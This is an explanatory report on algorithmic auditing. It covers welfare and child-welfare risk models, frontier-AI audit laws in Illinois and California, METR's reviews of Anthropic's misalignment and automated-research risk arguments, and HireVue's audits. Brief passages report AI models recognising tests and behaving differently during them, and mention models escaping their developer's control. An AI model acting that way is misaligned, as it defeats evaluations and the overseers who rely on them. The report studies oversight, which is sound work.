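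People drew different lessons from the investigation that Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective", although the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI. De Zwart thought the idea was wrong from the start and that no bias test could have fixed it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers who were biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in need.

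Berkers has a point, because the pilot model erred in the same directions as the caseworkers. On bias alone, the evidence does not show that the model was worse than the process it replaced. But a new system needs some advantage to justify its expense and intrusion, and on Lighthouse's figures this one had none. Someone weighing benefits against harms could therefore agree with the Participation Council that the city should stop, without sharing its view of rights. The bias among caseworkers remained, and by the time of the 2025 story the city had postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

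### The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County

Amsterdam's model never got beyond a pilot, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, the tool gives staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate. If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrules the tool. Reports of abuse or severe neglect lead to an investigation whatever the score.

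Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years. More precisely, the model predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Placement is evidence of harm, but it also depends on what officials notice and how they respond.

*The Devil is in the Details*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined the choices the tool's designers made. It used records of reports from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a version in use in 2021. One of these choices was to give each household the score of its highest-scoring child. In a family whose three children scored 5, 10 and 18, the tool would recommend investigating a report about the first child because of the third child's score. Under this rule, it would have labelled 33% of Black households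 high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the difference.

Another choice was to include records that families can never erase, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. In 27% of reports about Black households, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of reports about other households. The tool also used records of behavioural-health treatment, which can reveal a disability. Such a record for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points when all other data was the same.

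The auditors then retrained the model without these records. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would rank a child whom the authorities later removed above one they did not. Leaving out the permanent "ever in" records lowered this from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out all the disputed records lowered it by less than 0.01. This is a strong argument against using the records, which burden some families and add almost nothing to the predictions. Accuracy could still fall further among the few children in greatest danger without much effect on the overall figure, so the county should check that group before dropping any records.

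Evaluations of the tool in use have been more favourable. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) judges the tool by what changed when the county introduced it. Before then, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

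The researchers also looked for mistakes. Cases where staff declined to investigate and the child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care fell by 4% for both groups, but rose among the highest-scoring families. The overall racial gap in investigations narrowed sharply at first and then widened again, but the improvement among the highest-scoring families lasted.

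Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, which is a reason to want confirmation from others. The county commissioned a separate evaluation from Stanford University, which it summarises in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The summary reports smaller racial gaps in investigations, in cases opened for services and in removals, but marks only the change in cases opened as statistically significant. The later period in the comparison included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the evaluators had to adjust for it. An earlier Stanford evaluation had found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

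A third group of researchers compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions staff made while using it, and found that the recommendations alone were more racially unequal (GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

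These results sound contradictory, but each study compared the tool with something else:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU | The tool as built and the same tool with other design choices | Some choices burden Black and disabled people for little gain in accuracy |
| GroupLens | The tool's recommendations and staff decisions made with the tool | Staff decisions are less unequal |
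| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Decisions before and after the tool | Gaps and some errors became smaller |

All three results can be true. The tool may have made the county's decisions fairer than before and still be less fair than it could easily be. The ACLU and its partners state that they did not set out to judge whether the tool is "fair", so their findings do not show that families would be better off without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much an investigation harms or helps a family, and without knowing that, nobody can work out whether the tool does more good than harm.

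Both sides also rely on records of what the authorities did. Better evidence on children's safety comes from a Colorado county, where researchers randomised staff access to a similar tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced hospital stays for child injuries, an outcome that child-welfare staff don't control. *Better Together?* (2025) describes the trial, which belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Only 4% of the children in contact with the county's child-protection services were Black, so the trial is a weak guide to racial gaps in Allegheny County, where more than half of reports involve a Black child.

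### Involving the people affected

None of these measurements can show what families would accept. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed and interviewed people who work in algorithmic auditing. They found that support for involving the people a system might harm was more common than actually involving them, and recommended making such involvement a direct part of the audit.

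Spain's interior ministry uses a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how the Eticas Foundation worked with victims to audit the system from outside after the ministry refused to allow an audit. The foundation criticised VioGén for underestimating risk. These women were in danger if officials did too little, whereas welfare applicants usually fear that officials will do too much. An auditor who had not spoken to the victims might have counted only the people wrongly flagged as dangerous.

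Consultation provides limited evidence. Fifteen members of the Participation Council, which ceased to exist in 2024, could not speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. De Koning thought fear of another scandal had made agreement impossible, but that fear was also relevant to whether recipients would trust the system. Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the project because the council's advice changed the model's variables. The council's main advice, however, was to stop the project, which the city did only after the pilot.

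According to the ACLU, people affected by the tool in Allegheny County suggested better training and hiring, changes to state law and a different relationship between the agency and the community. An auditor who asks families only how to improve the score would miss these suggestions.

### Selective targets and uncounted benefits

Critics of civil-society audits object that the auditors pick systems they already distrust, look for harm and rarely measure benefits. The critics are partly right, because outside auditors do pick their targets, and an auditor who has measured only harm cannot show that a system does more harm than good.

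However, hand-picking a system does not make the findings about it wrong. Rotterdam's model treated women differently from men regardless of why journalists chose it. Independent evaluations of public systems in use are still scarce, as *Applied and Filtered* observes, so even an audit of a hand-picked system is useful. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse departed from the usual pattern by choosing a city that had tried hard to be fair. It tested whether the model worked well as well as whether it was biased.

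Civil-society groups also argue that the owners of a system already promote its benefits. Amsterdam projected savings from its system, and Allegheny County paid for evaluations of its own. A group with little money can reasonably concentrate on what the owner has left out. But owners' claims need checking too. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check still lists fairer treatment and better detection among the model's advantages, though the entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after Amsterdam stopped the pilot because it could not rule out discrimination.

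Whether an auditor needs to measure a system's benefits depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. An auditor can show that a system breaches an absolute right without measuring its benefits. The benefits matter for a right such as privacy, because an intrusion that achieves nothing cannot be necessary. An auditor who recommends withdrawing a system on the balance of its effects has to estimate what people would lose without it. In Allegheny County, that estimate would include the harm to children whom staff might have left in danger without the system.

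## Auditing the developers of the most capable AI models

Allegheny County can compare its tool's scores with what later happened to the children. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such record for the harms that worry lawmakers most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An auditor therefore has to judge how well the company has prepared for harms that have never happened.

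Compliance, risk-management and civil-society audits overlap more here than elsewhere. The company writes a safety framework that sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A law then requires the company to follow that framework, so a risk limit chosen by managers becomes a legal duty. The auditor may be a private firm or a non-profit group such as METR.

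A favourable audit report could mean that the company followed its framework, that the framework is adequate, or that society should accept the remaining risk. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that helps more than half of a group of untrained volunteers complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a pathogen. Its new model helps 40% of the volunteers complete the tasks, and the company releases it.

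| Question | What the auditor would examine | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Whether staff ran the test as promised and 40% is the true result | An auditor with access to the records |
| Is the framework adequate? | Whether the tasks resemble the real work and whether a limit of 50% is too high | Specialists, who may disagree |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable to society? | How likely an attack is, who would suffer and what people gain from the model | The public, through its lawmakers |

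### The Illinois audit, step by step

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for these companies, but neither requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

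Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit only of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that changes the model. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very powerful model but less revenue is therefore exempt.

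From January 2027, these companies must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. New York's hiring law has no such list, which is partly why researchers there couldn't tell which employers were breaking it.

The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

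The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or the auditor's own tests of a model. An auditor could argue that some of this is reasonably necessary too, but a company that wanted to limit the audit to documents could dispute that.

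The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
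- the lead auditor's signature.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The audit provisions don't entitle them to an unredacted one, though the Act's drafters apparently expected them to hold some, since it exempts any unredacted copies they have from freedom-of-information requests. Employees who manage these risks may be the state's best way of learning what a company has redacted, because they can report violations to the attorney general and the Act protects them from retaliation.

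The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A damaging report, which the company has to publish, may well deter it more than the penalty would.

### What a clean report would mean

The Illinois audit tests whether a company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to write a framework describing its approach to ten topics, and to follow it. The topics include the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The section doesn't set the thresholds, and the auditor's report doesn't have to include an opinion on them, so an auditor could find a company compliant even if its thresholds are lax.

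The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold, for instance if the old test no longer distinguishes between models. But an auditor who checks only compliance has to accept the new threshold whatever the reason.

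Making a framework binding may also weaken it. Illinois can fine a company for breaking a promise in its own framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "we will consider further safeguards" to "we will not release the model". An auditor could rarely find a company in breach of the first promise.

The auditor might still indirectly assess whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, because the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company publicly describes its risk as low, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section should ask whether the evidence supports that description. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor could think the company was wrong without finding a violation.

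### Standards for a profession that barely exists

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed professional rules. Nobody has written equivalent rules for judging the safety of frontier models, so critics can fairly ask which standards auditors should follow.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing for developers, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors and firms that already audit algorithms might acquire the expertise before 2028.

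The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to the state's bill on registering AI auditors. Its representative called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but the uneven first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act support its point.

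Much of ordinary auditing practice still applies, however. An auditor of any subject has to plan the work, stay independent, choose a defensible sample and keep the evidence. With those skills, an auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether managers acted on the results. But scientists still disagree about how much testing would show that a model can't help someone make a weapon, and auditing skills alone can't settle that question.

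The lack of standards is therefore a weak reason to delay auditing whether companies keep their promises, which is most of what Illinois requires. But without standards, there is strong reason to distrust an auditor who also certifies that a model is safe. The public may not notice the difference, so auditors should state prominently whether they examined the company's compliance with its promises or the model's safety.

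### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California has done the reverse with SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires AI developers to undergo audits, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) at one point misleadingly describes them as "audit requirements".

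SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when it will suspend them. It must consider their technical expertise, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge a market rate, but its fee may not depend on its findings.

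The bill was more ambitious in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it. That version would have required the state to write two standards for AI systems. The law Newsom signed does not include this requirement.

| July 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| A seven-member commission on AI standards and safety | The Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups |
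| A "minimum compliance standard" for meeting state law | Dropped |
| An "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the law | Dropped |
| IVOs able to verify that a system's risk is at an appropriate level | IVOs with expertise in assessing risks and identifying suitable methods |
| Procedures for suspending or removing AI auditors | Kept, but for IVOs |
| A statement that the state does not endorse any AI system | Kept |

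The July version addressed whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would have required IVOs to be able to judge the level of risk given the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affected and the severity of possible harm. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. Two IVOs could assess the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions, and both could keep their status. The working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, may narrow those differences.

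The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that nobody has to hire an IVO. Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to hire one. An early draft would have given them a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, and a later one would have required courts to presume that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Fewer companies may volunteer as a result, but those that do will have less to gain from choosing an undemanding auditor.

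AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. Anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law will have to register from January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Journalists and academics who only test a system's outputs should be unaffected, since they don't examine internal controls.

Registered auditors may not review their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the same area at the auditee in the past 12 months, and people working on the audit may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier version of these rules would have kept auditors from taking a job there for a year afterwards. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

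Under AB 1405, the audit report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would have helped readers of New York's hiring audits, who often could not tell what was missing. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must also follow widely recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording allows for the possibility that suitable standards may not be available, which the Illinois law does not address.

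### Virginia, Congress and the EU

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study and recommend how the state could license independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the ones in Illinois and California.

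In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals before it, none of which had become law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer. By contrast, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Illinois would let companies comply with a federal law instead of its own, provided the federal law requires equivalent audits.

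The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate models that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. If evaluators are as scarce as Latham & Watkins expects, companies could use the second exception often.

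### What METR found at Anthropic

No auditor has yet carried out an Illinois audit, but METR has reviewed the kind of evidence such an audit would examine. Anthropic's August risk report argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument depends on Anthropic's views that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that its staff would probably have noticed severe misalignment, and that its precautions would probably limit much of the harm from any misalignment they missed. The report also includes a review of this argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which does not replace an independent review.

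METR published its assessment of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

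The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

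The shared conclusion that the risk is low depends on the model's limited abilities, so it becomes outdated as soon as a company trains a more capable model. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow. If good safeguards had kept the risk low instead, a reader could expect the next model to benefit from them too.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had begun giving METR much better access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. For its next assessment, METR used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, which could make other dangers arrive sooner.

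METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The remaining risk can therefore be low even when it is doubtful that a company has applied its own framework correctly. An Illinois auditor would have to concentrate on the threshold, while someone asking only whether the models were dangerous in July might ignore it.

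Better access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

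*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Still, its reviews don't appear to favour Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Gyges is right about authority, however, because METR can criticise a risk report but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

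Anthropic has proposed making such reviews compulsory for developers of advanced models. Under its June 2026 plan, quoted in the California committee's analysis, an independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and be able to question the developer. The evaluator would then publish a view on whether the report's information was adequate, its analysis rigorous, its redactions appropriate and its assessment of the level of risk correct. This goes further than Illinois's requirements because the evaluator would judge the quality of the developer's reasoning as well as its compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards.

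### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government, tests the models themselves. Its staff examine whether an advanced model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how it behaves when it works on its own, and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. They often do this before release, so the company can fix what they find.

A public institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and it can draw on national-security expertise that a private auditor would struggle to obtain. But it has relied mainly on developers to grant access voluntarily, and it does not certify models as safe. Developers and ministers can use its tests to learn what a model can do, though the tests don't normally show whether the company has followed its own framework. Checking that requires examining the company's records and decisions.

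The United States has taken a similar approach. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model without the developer's consent remains unusual.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A company may be called "independently audited" whether the auditor spent a week reading documents or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4).

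The levels differ largely in how much the auditor has to trust the company's claims. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the company as a whole. The two highest levels are meant to rule out serious deception, but auditors don't yet have all the technical means to do that. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

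Accountants' "limited" and "reasonable" assurance also describe how much work supports a conclusion. The new scale adds the possibility that the evidence is false, which is sensible when a company can decide which model, test or log the auditor sees. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so an honest company may unknowingly pass on misleading results.

By this scale, METR's October review, which relied on a single document, gave little assurance, and its November work gave considerably more. The Illinois law does not specify a level of assurance. An auditor might satisfy it by reading the framework and checking a sample of records without interviewing anyone, or by spending months testing the company's controls. The report must describe the audit's methods, but readers will be able to tell these audits apart only if the company's redactions leave enough of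 that description.

### Harms below the threshold

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, is concerned that AI assessments may miss the harms that affect people most. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk gives reason for this concern, since it covers only risks that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

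If a chatbot's advice on self-harm contributed to 60 deaths in 60 households over a year, the total would be above 50, but each death would be a separate incident, and bad advice is not on the Act's list. The company could receive a clean audit that year without the auditor examining how the chatbot responds to distressed teenagers. A company could also receive a clean audit if employers used its model to reject applicants unfairly, however many people were affected. Anthropic's proposal has a similar gap, since the testing Amodei calls for covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

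A narrow audit still has a good argument behind it. Outsiders can pose as teenagers and record what a chatbot tells them, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did. But they can't safely test whether it would help make a pathogen, and they can't inspect a model that a company uses only internally. Other laws already cover discrimination. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and asking them to examine every possible harm could leave them too little time to examine any of them properly.

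These are reasons to have other audits too, and California's laws leave more room for them. AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed to comply with any state law, which could include laws against discrimination. But California lawmakers removed the July version's requirement to consider the people a system affects. An IVO that wants to examine everyday harms will need a client willing to pay for it.

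Supporters of outside audits usually compare them to audits of company accounts. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that backed both California bills, called them a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Transparency Coalition points out that accountancy firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of the energy company Enron. The threat of ruin probably makes auditors more careful, but it did not protect Enron's investors. Accounting rules defined what accurate accounts look like, so investigators could eventually show that Enron's were false, whereas an AI auditor who approves a weak framework may not have broken any rule.

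## How the three kinds of audit judge the same product

An auditor can find that a frontier developer has kept its promises without deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same can happen with an ordinary product, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. The next few paragraphs use an invented example, a hiring tool that decides which applicants get an interview. Three auditors examine its records for the same year.

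### One hiring tool and three verdicts

Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 300 advanced (30%), and of the 500 in group B, 125 advanced (25%). The first auditor, working under a law like New York City's, calculates group B's impact ratio as 25% ÷ 30%, or 0.83, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The employer publishes the ratio and has done what the law requires.

The second auditor works for the employer. The employer's risk team estimates a 2% chance each year of a discrimination claim and a cost of $3 million per claim, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. Making both groups advance at the same rate would cost $150,000, and the employer plans to replace the tool in a year. The employer declines the fix, and the auditor confirms that the risk is within the employer's limits.

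The third auditor comes from a non-profit and calculates that if group B had advanced at group A's rate, 150 of its members would have got interviews, 25 more than actually did. Of the 40 applicants who had disclosed a disability, only four advanced. The auditor also asks whether high scores predict good job performance, and learns that the employer has never checked.

| Auditor | Criterion | Result | Verdict |
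|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The law's required calculation | Impact ratio of 0.83 | The employer has complied |
| Risk management | Expected cost to the employer | $60,000 a year, against $150,000 for a fix | Leave the tool alone |
| Civil society | Effect on applicants | 25 fewer interviews for group B, and 4 of 40 disabled applicants advanced | Investigate before using the tool again |

All of these calculations are correct, although some depend on assumptions that the auditors should state. The figure of 25 depends on the employer holding more interviews. If it can interview only 425 people, as it did, equal rates would give group B about 17 more places and group A 17 fewer. The disability figure covers only 40 people, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If disabled applicants had the same chance as everyone else, four or fewer would advance only about once in 200 years of hiring.

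The verdicts differ because the criteria depend on different facts. If six fewer people in group B had advanced, the impact ratio would have fallen to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold, while the third auditor's count would only have risen from 25 to 31. If the employer planned to keep the tool for three years, the fix could save $180,000 in expected claims and would be worth buying, even though the tool treated applicants the same as before.

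Whether the score predicts job performance matters for both groups. If it doesn't, the tool rejected 1,075 people for no good reason, 700 of them in group A, and equal selection rates would not fix that.

One auditor's finding can also change another's conclusion. Suppose the non-profit group published its figure for disabled applicants and the chance of a claim rose to 6% a year. The expected loss would then be $180,000, and the employer would have a financial reason to pay for a fix that also helped disabled applicants.

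### HireVue's first audit

HireVue sells software that lets employers interview candidates by video with no interviewer present. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the group charged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition. It also objected that HireVue judged applicants by their appearance, using a secret algorithm that did not meet international principles for AI. These charges were about honesty and whether employers should assess people this way at all, so a table of selection rates could not have settled them.

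HireVue then hired ORCAA, which carried out its audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, from their recorded answers and performance in psychological games. The employer interviewed the candidates with the highest scores, rejected those with the lowest and had a person review the rest.

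ORCAA asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and how those failures would affect them. These people included HireVue's staff, a client, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns, and HireVue listed the steps it would take. This was closest to a risk-management audit, although ORCAA consulted people whom such an audit could have ignored.

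HireVue already had a stricter rule on bias than New York's law would later impose. It tested whether a gap between groups was large, mainly by the four-fifths rule, and whether it was statistically significant. If a gap was both, HireVue would not release the assessment. If the evidence was only partial, it would advise employers not to reject anyone on the basis of the score. The invented tool above would apparently get that advice. Its ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant because one that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, below HireVue's cut-off of 5%.

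A change HireVue made after the audit shows why it matters which difference between groups a company measures. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because the candidate had said too little. Minority candidates gave very short answers more often, so people reviewed more of their videos. HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, and the difference in review rates disappeared. ORCAA does not report whether the candidates who gave those answers did better or worse as a result.

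ORCAA also tested validity in a limited sense. It found that the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. This doesn't show that the scores predict who will do the job well. If human reviewers overrate fluent speakers, software that accurately reproduces their scores will overrate them too. *Outsider Oversight* cites HireVue among companies that critics accused of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from whether their products work.

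### The dispute over what ORCAA had cleared

In January 2021 HireVue announced ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. Replacing "The" with the company's name could easily make the sentence seem to cover everything HireVue sold. ORCAA had not audited the custom assessments HireVue built for individual clients, and it had relied on HireVue's account of how far the repairs had progressed.

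The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that it had made the report available and that its press release specified which use ORCAA had examined. Its chief data scientist said the company had worked with ORCAA to choose a "representative" case. But ORCAA's report describes the case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA's description is more credible because ORCAA wrote it before the dispute began and had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case.

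Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue defined the audit's narrow scope, but HireVue told The Markup that ORCAA had asked for a single use case and that nobody had limited the auditors' access. Either way, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data.

HireVue dropped facial analysis at around the same time, but had begun phasing it out before ORCAA started its audit. It had stopped using candidates' facial movements in new models and was removing them from older ones at each model's yearly review. Birhane and colleagues point out that HireVue announced the change only after EPIC's complaint. The complaint may have had an effect, but the timing doesn't prove it.

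The change was also smaller than some reports suggested. Candidates still recorded themselves on video, and software could still score what they said, although The Markup wrote that HireVue had eliminated video from its interviews. Many candidates had never faced automated scoring, since only about 20% of HireVue's customers used it, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

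### HireVue's later audits and a disability complaint

In April 2021, HireVue released a second commissioned audit, which examined the occupational psychology behind its assessments (HireVue, 2021). The auditor, Landers Workforce Science, found "no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach", which does not rule out lesser weaknesses.

New York's law then created demand for a different kind of audit. According to HireVue, DCI Consulting began auditing HireVue's algorithms in January 2023 for bias by race, gender and the two combined, across several job levels. HireVue is also among the vendors in the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Because the city lets employers rely on pooled data, several employers can post the same results for one vendor's tool, and those repeated results are only one piece of evidence.

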